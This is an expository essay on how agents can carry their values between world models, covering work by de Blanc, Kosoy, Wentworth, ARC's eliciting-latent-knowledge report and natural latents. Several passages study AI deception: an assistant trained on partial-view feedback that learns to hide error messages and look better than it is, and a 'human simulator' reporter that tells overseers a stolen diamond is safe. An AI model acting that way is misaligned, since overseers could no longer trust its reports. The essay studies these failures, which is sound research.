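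Feng and Meng (2026), in *Recursive memory for prediction and generation*, studied how much memory such approximations need. For known sources in which every hidden state can follow every other, they found that a fixed amount of memory is enough to answer questions about the future to a given accuracy, no matter how far ahead. Simulating the future one symbol at a time can take more. If a simulator updates its memory only from the symbols it has produced, its small errors add up, and the memory it needs grows with the logarithm of the simulation's length. It doesn't need this extra memory if it can pick a hidden state at random, keep it private and run the original model from there. An agent thus has a practical reason to keep hidden states, even if it cares only about observations.

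Feng and Meng also show that stating a quantity can take much less memory than keeping it up to date. Suppose a parent wants to know on how many of the last 30 days a child ate breakfast. One number is enough today, but tomorrow the oldest day drops out of the count, and to update it the parent has to know whether the child ate breakfast that day. An agent with this kind of utility function therefore has to remember more about its past than its current utility.

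### Rewards that predictions leave out

Baisero and Amato (2021), in *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations*, worked out when a reward on hidden states can be recovered from predictions alone. They studied models that replace hidden states with the probabilities of "tests", such as "if I move left and then right, I will see a wall". For each test, one can list its probability from every hidden state. A reward can be recovered if the list of its values in those states is a weighted sum of the tests' lists. The utility of A can be recovered, because it is 1 minus twice the probability of a 0. In the sealed room, every test has the same probability whether the person is fed or hungry, so no weighted sum can give the two states different values.

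One of their examples is a robot in a corridor of five cells. It gets a reward for picking up a load at one end when it has none, and another for dropping it at the other end. The robot can see whether it is at either end or in between, but not whether it is carrying anything. The load never affects what the robot sees, so the predictive model merges "loaded" with "unloaded" and shrinks from ten states to five. In this smaller model, the closest approximation to the reward is 0.5 at either end, loaded or not. A robot that maximises this goes to one end and stays there. In simulations, it averaged a reward of 0.6 on the original task, compared with 4.5 for the best policy and 1.2 for moving at random.

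Baisero and Amato checked 63 test problems, most of them from a standard collection, and found that 8 fail their condition. They solved 6 of the 8, and in 5 of those the policy based on the approximate reward did worse than the best policy. The losses matter because researchers wrote these problems to test planning methods and did not intend value to depend on something unobservable.

They fix this by tracking expected rewards alongside the probabilities of observations. The resulting model never needs more numbers than there were hidden states, and it recovered the best policies in their experiments. For the sealed room, it would keep one extra number, the probability that the person is fed. It can do this only because the agent already had a reward for that before the reduction, so the method preserves an old value but doesn't help decide whether that value still makes sense.

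Bisimulation, the test that merges states only if their rewards also match, has the same limitation. When the agent can't see the states, the test must also compare observations, and it then keeps A apart from B. It would still merge a state where a person is fed soup with one where they are fed bread if the agent valued both equally and nothing later depended on the difference.

Bisimulation can also separate states with the same predictions and the same immediate reward. For example, one state might lead with equal chance to a box that is sure to click or a box that is sure to stay silent, while another state leads to a box with a 50% chance of clicking. Bisimulation separates these states because they lead to different kinds of box. This distinction matters to an agent that wants the outcome settled in advance, but not to one that only wants clicks.

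Because bisimulation depends on the rewards, agents with different values get different reduced models. It therefore can't provide a single reduced model for all agents, which was the appeal of causal states. It also can't determine on its own whether the feeding and reversed models are equivalent, because someone must first assign a reward to "hungry" in the reversed model. The two models match exactly if that reward is 1 but not if it is 0.

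### Values defined by experiments

Kosoy (2019), in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, proposed a kind of reward that already has a value in every model, so an agent never has to translate it between models. The proposal is for agents that care about things they don't perceive. In Kosoy's example, Alice lives in Dominica and donates to a malaria charity that saves someone in Africa, but she usually doesn't see the result.

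Kosoy first considers attaching rewards to hidden states and finds that an agent can then be unable to learn what to do. In one example, two hypotheses recommend opposite actions, but the agent sees the same thing whatever it does, as with the feeding and reversed models. Kosoy concludes that the problem is the reward, comparing it to caring about a Flying Spaghetti Monster whose existence makes no difference to anything. Caring about the well-being of people in Africa is different, because one can measure their well-being.

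Kosoy therefore attaches rewards to "instrumental states". An instrumental state specifies, for each action, the probability of every observation and the instrumental state that follows that observation. Two instrumental states differ only if an agent could tell them apart by some course of action. They resemble causal states for an agent that acts, but they cover every conceivable environment rather than a single source.

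A reward function on these states must assign a gamble between two states the average of their rewards, because no experiment can distinguish the gamble from a single state that makes the same predictions. The function must also be continuous, so differences that appear only in the very distant future can have only a tiny effect on the reward.

Kosoy proved that the functions meeting these conditions are exactly those that an experiment can estimate. In such an experiment, the agent follows a plan that is sure to end and then scores what it saw, with the average score equal to the reward of the starting state. The agent that values state A watches the next symbol and scores 1 for a 1 and −1 for a 0. The average score is 1 if the source is in A and 0 if it is in B.

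The agent does not have to carry out the experiment. Kosoy imagines an agent that makes paperclips inside a closed box by pulling levers on the outside. It could open a shutter to see the paperclips, but this would also start the machinery and ruin them. The agent therefore keeps the shutter closed most of the time and still values the paperclips behind it. If it were rewarded for pleasant observations instead, it could only earn that reward by looking. Kosoy also proved a limit on how much reward an agent loses while learning if it alternates between acting and running such experiments. The proof covers agents that can see which state they are in but don't yet know what that state is worth.

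First, Kosoy's proposal gives up any value that no experiment could estimate. The feeding, empty and reversed models all correspond to the same instrumental state, so every reward function of this kind assigns equal value to sending food and keeping it. Kosoy also describes a wider class of rewards that may depend on the agent's record of its own actions. An agent with such a reward could value having sent food, but it would still value sending it even if it became convinced that food left the person hungry. Kosoy notes another weakness of the wider class, that for any behaviour it contains a reward under which that behaviour is optimal.

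The proposal also has trouble with the agent's own death. Suppose a bodyguard robot can save someone only by blocking bullets with its body. If the robot observes nothing after its destruction, every world in which it is gone has the same instrumental state and reward, whether or not the person survives. Reichenbach raised the same difficulty using the example of life insurance.

Kosoy considers several solutions. One is to assume that the robot goes on as a "ghost" that watches the world without affecting it, but Kosoy considers this fragile. Allowing unobservable rewards solves the problem but removes any guarantee that the agent can learn. A third option is to let the agent take advice from someone else about how much to value what happens after its death. Kosoy speculates that people who sacrifice themselves for others may be relying on their society in this way, but points out that this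 could not explain a sacrifice by humanity as a whole.

An agent that starts with utilities for hidden states also has to turn them into rewards of Kosoy's kind, usually in one of several possible ways. In the two-state source, the agent could instead watch the next two symbols and score 1.5 if both are 1 and −0.5 otherwise. This also averages 1 in state A and 0 in state B, so it agrees with the one-symbol experiment as long as the agent is right about the source. If the agent then discovers that the source alternates between 1 and 0, and a 1 is due next, the one-symbol experiment gives 1 and the two-symbol experiment gives −0.5. The agent's old utilities do not determine which is right. Kosoy suggests choosing the reward function with the shortest description, but leaves the question open. That choice would make the agent's values depend on the language used for the description.

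### Learning hidden values from judgments

An agent can also try to learn what hidden states are worth from the judgments of someone who cares about them. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, studied how much an agent can learn from such judgments when the person sees only part of what happens. In their model, the person compares two sets of observations, forms beliefs about the hidden events behind each, and usually picks the one with the higher expected value, more often when the difference is larger. With unlimited comparisons, a learner that knows the person's beliefs can work out every difference between these expected values. It can't detect changes to the person's values that leave all those differences the same. Lang and colleagues call these undetectable changes the "ambiguity".

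A person's values for hidden states can sometimes be recovered from their values for observed pasts. Suppose a person values state A at *a* and state B at *b*, and knows how the two-state source works. To this person, a past with *n* ones since the last 0 is worth (*a* + *nb*)/(*n* + 1). The values for *n* = 0 and *n* = 1 differ by (*a* − *b*)/2, so a learner who knows both can calculate how much more the person values A than B, even though neither of them ever sees the hidden state.

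In other cases the ambiguity is large. In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, an AI assistant installs software and the person sees only a log. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant set error messages to be hidden, so the person's judgments determine only the average value of the two cases. Suppose the person thinks the cases equally likely and the average is 5. Their judgments then fit values of 6 for leaving errors visible and 4 for hiding them, but they fit values of −90 and 100 equally well. An assistant that adopted the second pair would hide errors on purpose.

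Training methods usually assume that the person giving feedback sees everything. Lang and colleagues proved that an assistant trained this way can learn to look better than it is, or to waste effort showing that it did well. In four simulated cases, the usual method never found the best behaviour, while a method that accounted for the person's limited view found it in three, once by luck.

That method requires knowing what the person believes. Suppose someone always wants the agent outside the sealed room to send food. They may believe the feeding model and want the person inside to be fed, or believe the reversed model and want the person to go hungry. Their choices between sending and keeping food can't distinguish these explanations, however many choices they make. Lang and colleagues proved that where there is no ambiguity, a small error about someone's beliefs leads to only a small error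 about their values. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) similarly traces how mistakes in a model of the world distort beliefs about hidden states and then the reward a learner infers. But mistaking a believer in the reversed model for a believer in the feeding model is a large error, and it reverses the inferred value.

People also don't have beliefs about every detail of the world. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) therefore describes each possible history by the features a person uses to judge it, called the person's ontology. It gives conditions under which the person's judgments fully determine their values, provided the learner already knows the ontology and how the person forms beliefs about those features. In the sealed room, the learner would have to know beforehand that the person thinks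 in terms of food and hunger, and what they believe food does behind the hatch.

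## Agents that carry values from one model to another, 2008 to 2022

An agent that keeps only its predictions gives up every value that doesn't affect those predictions. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI researcher and blogger, described a case in which most people would refuse to give up such a value. Over the following years, people working on AI safety looked for ways to carry an agent's values into a new model.

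### A ship beyond the horizon

The expansion of the universe is accelerating, so a ship that travels far enough will reach places from which no signal can ever get back to Earth. Yudkowsky imagined launching one at nearly the speed of light towards a distant supercluster of galaxies, where its passengers would found a colony. Nobody on Earth would see the ship cross a boundary, because its light would keep arriving, growing redder and fainter. In one model, the ship carries on and the colonists live happily, while in another it vanishes as soon as nothing it does can affect Earth again. People on Earth would observe the same things forever in both models, but launching the ship does some good only in the first.

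The choice resembles Reichenbach's example of life insurance, but the evidence differs. Reichenbach could point out that the world had outlasted everyone who had died so far, whereas no one can cite an earlier ship that was found to still exist after it crossed the horizon.

Yudkowsky argued instead that we assign probabilities to general laws of physics, not separately to the ship's survival, and favour the simplest laws that fit the evidence. Those laws include the conservation of energy, and they imply that the ship continues to exist. He called this believing in the "implied invisible". A model in which the ship vanishes needs an extra law, so a simplicity prior gives it a lower probability. Adding a billion galaxies doesn't lower a model's probability if they obey laws the model already has.

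The extra law would also have to treat Earth as special, since it removes the ship but not Earth. One of Yudkowsky's readers asked whether the passengers should worry that Earth would vanish during their journey, because Earth crosses the horizon as seen from the ship. The flat description of the heated disc also needs a special place, a hot centre that no inhabitant can locate.

How much this helps in the sealed room depends on why the agent believes someone is inside. If it watched a person go in, ordinary laws imply that the person is still there, and the model in which the room is empty needs an extra law that makes people vanish behind closed doors. If nobody saw anyone go in, the laws do not imply that anyone is there, and the agent needs other evidence.

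Some readers asked why a prior should penalise only the length of a theory's laws. A computer simulating the universe for people on Earth could save memory by deleting whatever crossed their horizon, so a prior that also penalised memory might favour the theory that the ship vanishes. Yudkowsky had pointed out that the known world has repeatedly turned out to be bigger than people thought, and that a rule counting every star against a theory would have failed each time. But astronomers eventually saw everything in that record, so it is weaker evidence about things that nobody will ever see.

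Yudkowsky argued against verificationism, the view that a statement means only what it implies for experience. One of his counterexamples was the claim that a chocolate cake once formed in the centre of the Sun and then dissolved. Nobody can test this claim, but it is surely false rather than meaningless. A reader in *Seq Rerun No Logical Positivist I*, a later discussion of his posts, objected that positivists can handle this example, because "Chocolate cakes rarely appear from nowhere" is testable and implies that there is probably no cake in the Sun now.

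A positivist who tries to deduce the ship's survival from tested laws in the same way has to choose between "energy is conserved everywhere" and "energy is conserved inside our horizon". Both laws pass the same tests, but only the first implies that the ship continues to exist. To prefer the first, the positivist has to treat two laws with the same observable consequences as different claims, which is what Yudkowsky wanted to show. In a later post, *The Fabric of Real Things*, he described the ship's continued existence as true but not testable.

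*This Territory Does Not Exist*, a 2020 reply, defends the stricter view. It argues that claims about what "really exists" are meaningless if they change nobody's expectations, which is different from claiming that the ship vanishes. Solomonoff induction, the formal simplicity prior Yudkowsky relied on, is a method for predicting observations. It averages over many programs that contain different things, and the essay argues that there is no reason to treat the contents of the simplest one as real.

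The essay concedes that the launch is "a tough question" for this view. It replies that kindness to a neighbour raises the same question, because nobody can check a neighbour's inner experience either, and that people will probably go on helping one another anyway. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the horizon creates a special problem. But an agent that calculates expected utility needs a probability that the colonists will be alive, and on the essay's view that probability doesn't refer to anything. The essay also doesn't explain how people could work out whom to help.

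### De Blanc's maps between models

De Blanc studied agents that, unlike the people deciding whether to launch the ship, lose track of what they want when they change models. Suppose someone builds an agent to keep a region of space at a certain temperature and defines temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum mechanics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, and can no longer tell which states count as success. De Blanc called this an ontological crisis and proposed a method for resolving it.

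The method applies to models that, like those of the sealed room, run step by step and have a finite number of hidden states. The available actions and observations stay the same when the model changes.

De Blanc looks for a translation map, φ, that assigns each state of the new model a probability distribution over the states of the old one. The utility of a new state is the average of the old states' utilities, weighted by those probabilities. For example, if a new state translates to an old state worth 10 with probability 0.3 and to one worth 0 with probability 0.7, the new state is worth 3.

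A second map goes from the old model to the new one. De Blanc chooses the two maps together so that each model imitates the other as closely as possible, which involves four comparisons:

1. Translate a new state into the old model, apply an action there and translate the result back. Compare this with the result of the same action in the new model.
2. Do the same for each old state, by way of the new model.
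3. Compare the probabilities of observations in each new state with those in its translation.
4. Compare the probabilities of observations in each old state with those in its translation.

He measures each mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average number of extra bits needed to record outcomes using a code based on the wrong probabilities. When a model is certain of an outcome, the mismatch is 1 bit if its imitation gives that outcome a probability of 1/2, and infinite if the imitation gives it a probability of 0. The best pair of maps has the smallest total mismatch over all states and actions.

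De Blanc wanted the maps to depend only on the structure of the models, not on the names of the states. φ should match two models perfectly if they have the same structure, and nearly perfectly if their structures are nearly the same.

De Blanc tested the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right and see whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc's program started from random maps and improved them step by step. It sometimes got stuck on inferior solutions, but the best of ten runs gave the translation below. The last column is for an agent with a different goal, which values the four old cells at 0, 1, 2 and 3 from left to right.

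| New cell | Old cell | Utility if only the right end counts | Utility if each cell further right is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The agent goes to the right-hand end, as most people would expect. De Blanc also checked how much is preserved when translating from one model to the other and back, and considered the result close to perfect in both directions. That is true of the old cells, which return to themselves with a probability of at least 0.85, but the new middle cell does so with a probability of only 0.28, because the old model has no middle cell.

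In an online reply to de Blanc, one reader objected that a finer model could turn a smooth utility function into a staircase. If a line of 10 positions becomes a line of 100, each old value might repeat ten times. A probabilistic map can avoid this by blending neighbouring values, as it does in the middle cell. The reader argued that the agent should also have preferences about translations, such as a preference for smooth or simple utility functions. Someone would have to choose those preferences, since neither model contains them.

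### The method in the sealed room

The two corridor models make different predictions, since an agent at the left end needs three moves to reach the right end in one and four in the other. We can also apply the method to models that make the same predictions, such as those of the sealed room.

The empty model's only state has to translate to "fed" with some probability *p* and to "hungry" with probability 1 − *p*. The observations match exactly because clicks have a probability of 1/2 everywhere, but the transitions differ. In the feeding model, sending food always leads to "fed", while going through the empty model leads there only with probability *p*. This mismatch is log₂(1/*p*) bits for each of the two starting states. Keeping the food similarly gives a mismatch of log₂(1/(1 − *p*)) bits for each. The total is smallest at *p* = 1/2, where it is 4 bits. The empty room therefore has a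 utility of 1/2, and the agent has no reason to send food.

That utility depends on which actions the agent has, not on any view about how good an empty room is. If the agent could send either soup or bread, and both left the person fed, two of its three actions would lead to "fed". The best *p*, and therefore the utility of the empty room, would then be 2/3. Adding bread as an option would make the agent switch from preferring a person with a 60% chance of being fed to preferring an empty room.

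For the reversed model, the method finds a perfect match by swapping "fed" and "hungry".

| Translation into the feeding model | Mismatch in transitions | Mismatch in observations | Utilities in the new model | Favoured action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty model, best map | 4 bits | 0 | 1/2 for the only state | neither |
| Reversed model, words swapped | 0 | 0 | "hungry" 1, "fed" 0 | send |
| Reversed model, words kept | infinite | 0 | "hungry" 0, "fed" 1 | keep |

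De Blanc's method ignores names, so it treats "hungry" in the reversed model as a new name for "fed" and chooses the middle row over the last one. A realist about the word "fed", who thinks it refers to a condition that people either are or aren't in, would reject this choice. De Blanc expected old and new models to resemble each other because both describe the same reality, but these two have exactly the same form and still contradict each other about whether somebody has eaten.

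Better evidence may not correct the mistake. Suppose the agent gets a microphone, and both models agree that a hungry person groans nine times out of ten and a fed person once in ten. The agent sends food, keeps hearing groans and adopts the reversed model. Swapping "hungry" and "fed" now makes the observations disagree, but the method compares observations only once and transitions once for every action, so the best compromise still translates "hungry" as "fed" with a probability of about 0.79. "Hungry" is then worth 0.79 and "fed" 0.21, and the agent keeps sending food to a person it can hear groaning.

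De Blanc called his method ad hoc and acknowledged that it would take too much computation for large models. He also left open how to find maps between models whose states have parts. This limitation matters in the room example because, when a single state covers everyone, the method cannot use the fact that "hungry" describes the same condition inside and outside the room. Even if the states had parts, the method would need a rule that each word must have the same translation everywhere.

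### Keeping the old model for values

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, a 2011 discussion on the forum LessWrong, one reader thought it was too early to look for an algorithm while so many philosophical problems remained open. Another asked why de Blanc had chosen the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the mismatch between two sets of probabilities that is not symmetric, since the result depends on which set is treated as the true one. The same reader wondered whether an agent would behave erratically as it changed models.

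The total score is less vulnerable to this than its parts, because it includes every comparison in both directions and so does not depend on which model came first. But an agent can still lose its values by changing models twice. If it moves from the feeding model to the empty one, the utilities 1 and 0 become 1/2. If new evidence then leads it back to the feeding model and it applies the method again, "fed" and "hungry" both get 1/2, so the agent no longer cares whether the person eats.

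A proposal from the LessWrong discussions would prevent this by having the agent keep its original model permanently and assign value only through that model's concepts. The agent could still build other models for prediction. The reader who suggested this thought that people already do something similar. Someone who learns that apples are made of atoms still wants apples and does not need to restate that desire in terms of atoms.

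A more formal version leaves the laws of the original model partly unspecified and requires every later hypothesis to include a map into the original. In the sealed room, the original model would contain a person who is fed or hungry but would not specify what food does. The feeding and reversed models would then be two hypotheses about the same person, with "hungry" meaning the same in both. An agent that came to believe the reversed model would withhold the food, as a realist would want.

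A drawback of the proposal is that an agent whose original model has no state for an empty room can never fully accept that nobody is there. Another participant in the discussions expected that such an agent would fit all its observations into its original concepts or, if those were too narrow, become more and more confused. The agent still needs someone to supply the maps. An agent that values atoms and learns quantum mechanics can keep the word "atom", but it has to find out which quantum states count as containing one.

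One contributor ranked the ways a translation could fail. The worst was a new utility function that resembled the old one with many errors, because the agent would still pursue it effectively and its builders might not notice the difference. The next worst was a function with only a few errors. A function the agent could not influence seemed safer, since the agent might do nothing. Others replied that the agent would still act on any unlikely model in which it could make a difference. By this reasoning, even an agent that is 99% sure the room is empty should send food if it thinks the feeding model is likelier than the reversed one.

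Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, credits de Blanc with defining the problem but argues that it is several problems that need different solutions. Some new models describe the same things in more or less detail, as the five-cell corridor does. In other cases, the agent learns that the object of its goal does not exist. Pärnpuu's example is an agent told to find his sister, when he has no sister. No map between models can produce a sister, and a method that always returns a map will make the agent look for somebody else.

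### Values that may point at nothing

John Wentworth, an independent researcher on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people want), published *The Pointers Problem* in 2020. In it, he asks which things in the world, or in another agent's model, correspond to the hidden variables on which a person's values depend. Those variables seem to the person to refer to real things, such as trees and other people's happiness. Some do, but others match nothing, as when someone cares about the happiness of ghosts.

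An AI system that tries to help someone therefore has to choose between the person's model, in which the values make sense but the predictions may be wrong, and a more accurate model of its own, in which the values may no longer have a meaning.

Asking people what they want does not avoid the dilemma. In one of Wentworth's examples, an AI system shows people pictures from possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. People rank a world low if they notice mass graves in the pictures, but they overlook killings that the pictures don't show. The system could conclude that people prefer genocides that stay out of the news. It could instead describe its possible actions and ask people to rank those, but they could not foresee all the consequences. They might even lack the necessary concepts, as people did before anyone had thought of genetic engineering.

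Watching what people do can similarly fail to reveal their whole utility function. Wentworth cares about the happiness of strangers whom none of his choices will ever affect, so his choices cannot reveal how much he cares. He can make good decisions without working out the total value of the world, because he only needs to know how his choices would change it.

Wentworth still thought that many hidden variables have counterparts in other models. Trees share a pattern, so we can learn about others by examining one, and even an alien with a very different model could discover that pattern. The same reasoning supports keeping the concept of hunger, which helps predict how people behave all over the world, but it does not show that anyone in the sealed room is hungry.

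Readers disagreed about whether a general method could find these counterparts. One argued against imposing a solution from outside, because how a person should react to learning that there are no ghosts depends on what that person values. That reader said a helper should handle it in a way the person would endorse. Another saw no crisis, because a person can still wish happiness to any ghosts that might exist.

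Another reply was that some translations will fail, and that a method need only report failure instead of returning a wrong answer. De Blanc's method could do this for the empty room if the agent treated a mismatch of 4 bits as a warning. But the swapped translation of the reversed model has no mismatch, so no mismatch threshold would detect the error.

Readers raised two difficulties with relying on an advanced AI system's understanding of ordinary language to solve the problem. People and the system could attach the same word to different concepts, just as "gravity" has meant different things in successive theories of physics. The system could also understand an instruction perfectly and still do something else, such as whatever gets people to press a button that rewards it.

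### Two answerers that fit the same training data

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), studied the difference between what is true and what a person would believe in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. The center's announcement, *ARC's first technical report*, identified the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI system's model of the world and a human's.

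Their example is a high-tech vault that protects a diamond. One trained network, the predictor, takes camera video and a proposed series of actions and forecasts what the camera will show. The system then picks actions whose forecasts look good to people. Some of those actions might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the forecast would still show a diamond. But the predictor must somehow take the tampering into account to forecast the video accurately. The researchers wanted to train a second network, the reporter, to use this information when answering questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

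An obvious approach is to train the reporter on simple cases where people are sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers hard questions correctly. Christiano and colleagues described two reporters that this training could produce.

The *direct translator* converts the predictor's internal variables into human concepts. If the predictor has a variable for what is at each point in space, the translator can search those points for the diamond and describe its location in human terms, such as "in the vault" or "in a robber's bag". The *human simulator* uses only the video and the actions to infer what a person who saw them would believe. Both give correct answers whenever people can tell what happened, so both fit the training data perfectly. When people can't detect a robbery, the translator still reports it, but the simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

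Labelling mistakes make the problem worse because they would lead training to favour the simulator. If people label 1,000 videos and a fake diamond fools them in 10, the simulator matches all 1,000 labels, while the translator matches only 990.

The two reporters differ from the feeding and reversed models of the room in an important way, because Christiano and colleagues relied on hidden facts that affect the forecast. They also assumed that whether the diamond is in the vault is a plain matter of fact. In the sealed room, hunger never affects a click. A network that learned only to predict clicks would not need to represent hunger, so even a perfect translator would have nothing to report about it.

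ARC offered prizes for ideas, hoping to make significant progress by the end of 2022, either towards a solution or towards understanding why the problem is hard. The announcement, *Prizes for ELK proposals*, warned that a search for any map from the AI system's model to the human one might find the human simulator, which translates the observations correctly and fills in everything else as a person would.

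The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal to reward reporters whose answers depend strongly on the predictor's internal state, since the human simulator's answers depend only on what people can observe. ARC's counterexample was a reporter that uses the internal state as a source of random numbers. If a person watching the video would think a theft 1% likely, this reporter announces a theft in about 1% of such cases, whether or not the diamond is there. Its answers vary with the internal state but contain no information about the diamond.

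A critic with a background in logic thought the problem was more fundamental. Training selects an interpretation of the predictor's internal variables that makes people's answers true, but a large network will usually allow many such interpretations. Some could match the word "diamond" with something unrelated to diamonds. The critic suggested training reporters on the judgments of experts who study the internal workings of networks, and following each of the predictor's concepts from when it first forms.

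EleutherAI, a research group, later began a practical project on the problem, and acknowledges in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that people still have no sure way to find out what a trained system believes. Wentworth took a different approach, studying concepts that come from the structure of the world and not from the agent that uses them. He discussed this research in a 2022 interview on the AXRP podcast, *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, and the work later led to natural latents.

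## Conditions that guarantee a translation between models, 2023 to 2026

De Blanc's method returns a translation for any pair of models, even if the new model has nothing that corresponds to what the agent valued. John Wentworth and David Lorell instead looked for conditions that guarantee a translation exists. They published the first version of this work in 2023 and a fuller one in *Natural Latents* in 2025. In the 2025 paper, they credit Quine with popularising the problem that models can make the same predictions with radically different internal structures. They also point out that people seem to share many concepts in practice. Babies can learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must have identified most of its possible meanings before hearing it.

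The paper starts with two agents, Alice and Bob, who each explain a pair of observations with a hidden variable. They give the same probability to every possible pair of observations, but their hidden variables may be entirely different. Alice wants a guarantee that her variable is a function of Bob's, so that each value of his determines a value of hers. With that guarantee, a utility function that depends on her variable carries over to Bob's model, where each value of his variable gets the utility of the corresponding value of hers.

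### Mediators and redundant variables

A hidden variable *mediates* between two observations if, for anyone who knows its value, neither observation gives further information about the other. For example, the bias of a die mediates between its rolls. A run of sixes is evidence that another six is likely, but it adds nothing for someone who already knows the bias. Wentworth and Lorell require both agents' variables to mediate, so that each agent can fully explain why the observations are related.

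A variable is *redundant* if either observation alone is enough to work it out. In a photograph of a red bicycle, any small patch of the bicycle's frame shows the colour, so the colour is redundant across the patches. A natural latent is a variable that both mediates and is redundant.

The paper's central result is that any mediator determines any redundant variable. Suppose Bob's variable mediates between two patches of the bicycle, but red and blue are still equally likely once its value is known. The patches are independent given that value, so a quarter of the time the first would be red and the second blue. But the two patches always match. The same contradiction arises if the probability of red is anything strictly between 0 and 1, so Bob's variable must determine the colour. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* gives a shorter algebraic proof.

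If Alice's variable is a natural latent, Bob's variable is guaranteed to determine it, because hers is redundant and his mediates. If Bob's variable is also a natural latent, each determines the other.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that Alice has a guarantee only if her variable is a natural latent. Bob could use the first observation as his hidden variable. It mediates trivially, since someone who knows the first observation can't learn more about it from the second. For the guarantee to hold, Alice's variable must then be a function of the first observation alone. Bob could also use the second observation, so her variable must be a function of that one alone too, and is therefore redundant.

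Bob's choice is less contrived than it may look, because Reichenbach's positivists made the same one when they supposed that one shadow in each pair controls the other. Copernicus can read "the bird is wagging its tail" from either shadow, so that statement has a counterpart in the positivists' theory, but "the bird is alive" is not guaranteed one if the shadows could continue after the bird died.

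*Minimal motivation of natural latents* gives an earlier version of the argument for many observations. Bob can use all the observations except one as his hidden variable, so Alice's hidden variable only has to be recoverable from the remaining observations when any one is missing. This weaker condition still guarantees a translation, but the translation may involve some randomness.

### Temperature and coin flips

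The temperature of a gas is close to being a natural latent. Each small region contains so many molecules that measuring one region gives a very precise estimate of the temperature. Collisions scramble the details, so once someone knows the temperature, the exact state of one region gives almost no information about a distant one. When de Blanc's temperature-controlling agent adopts quantum mechanics, it can therefore recover temperature from the new theory, as long as the theory explains everything the regions have in common. The agent would have no such guarantee if it valued the position of one atom.

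Natural latents can also connect different times. If someone shakes a jar of marbles for long enough, the arrangement afterwards depends on the earlier one only through what shaking cannot change, such as the number of red marbles. Counting the red marbles before or after the shaking gives the same number, so that number is a natural latent between the two times.

Wentworth and Lorell give an example with a coin whose bias is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The majority in the first batch is nearly redundant, because the second batch usually has the same majority. Before seeing any flips, Carol has 1 bit of uncertainty about the first majority. After seeing only the second batch, she has 0.058 bits on average,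 mostly from cases where the bias is close to one half.

When the conditions hold only approximately, their errors add up. The theorem then guarantees that someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority, and the actual uncertainty is about 0.04 bits. The translation works in only one direction, because biases of 0.6 and 0.9 both make a majority of heads almost certain. An agent that cares about the majority can therefore adopt a model that describes only the bias, but an agent that cares about the bias can't recover the bias from the majority.

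Whether a variable is a natural latent also depends on how the agents divide up what they see. A single roll of a die reveals little about its bias, but two batches of 500 rolls each give nearly the same estimate of it. The bias is therefore approximately natural across the batches but not across single rolls. The paper assumes that Alice and Bob have agreed on some division.

### The sealed room

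In the sealed room, we can take two successive sounds as the observations. They are independent, so all four combinations of click and silence occur. A variable that someone could read from either sound would need the same value in all four, so it must be a constant. A constant also mediates between the sounds, since they are already independent. The only natural latent is therefore a constant, and caring about a constant gives an agent no reason to prefer one action to another.

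"Fed" mediates between the sounds because they are independent given its value, but it is not redundant. So the agent has no guarantee that other models will contain anything corresponding to it, and the empty model contains nothing that does.

A person's hunger fails the test, but that is not evidence that the agent should stop caring about it. The position of the hot centre in Poincaré's disc and the solar system's absolute velocity also fail, because no observation reveals them. The theorem gives the same result for all three, but the good arguments for dropping those two don't apply to hunger.

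More evidence from the room would change the result. Suppose the agent gets a microphone that picks up groans and a receiver for signals from what the feeding model describes as a blood-sugar monitor. The person is fed half the time. Each device correctly indicates whether they are fed or hungry with the same probability, and the devices' errors are independent.

| How often each device is right | Uncertainty about "fed" after one reading | Most uncertainty that a mediator can leave |
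|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.47 bits | 0.94 bits |
| 99% | 0.08 bits | 0.16 bits |
| 99.9% | 0.01 bits | 0.02 bits |

The agent starts with 1 bit of uncertainty, so the guarantee for 90% is almost useless. At 99%, anyone who knew Bob's hidden variable could guess whether the person was fed and be wrong at most about 8% of the time.

The agent needs two signs for this. If it had only the microphone and the clicks, Bob could treat the groans as random noise, because they would be unrelated to the clicks. With two signs, his model has to explain why groans and low blood-sugar readings occur together, and whatever explains that must also carry most of the information about "fed".

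### A function between variables that describe different things

Bob could explain the two signs without a person, by supposing that the room contains a machine with two settings. In one setting it groans and transmits low readings, and in the other it is quiet and transmits high ones. Alice's "fed" is then approximately a function of the machine's setting, as the theorem implies. If she carried her utility function over to Bob's model, she would give the quiet setting a utility of about 1 and the groaning one about 0, although the model contains nobody who could go hungry. Two models can match in form and still be about different things, as when the same mathematics describes pollen grains and share prices.

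The agent can get a perfect guarantee without any sign from the room. Suppose it tosses a coin to decide whether to send food, and two clerks each write down the decision. In the feeding model, the person is fed exactly when the agent sends food, so either record shows whether the person is fed, and that fact explains why the records agree. In the reversed model, the person is hungry exactly when the agent sends food, so the same holds for whether the person is hungry. Both facts are natural latents over the two records, so each is a function of the other, and that function pairs "fed" with "hungry". An agent that used it to carry its values over to the reversed model would keep sending food while believing that the food left the person hungry.

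The theorem also puts no limit on how complicated the function can be. Bob could encrypt the first observation and use the encrypted version as his hidden variable. Alice's variable would still be a function of Bob's, but nobody could compute that function in practice without the key.

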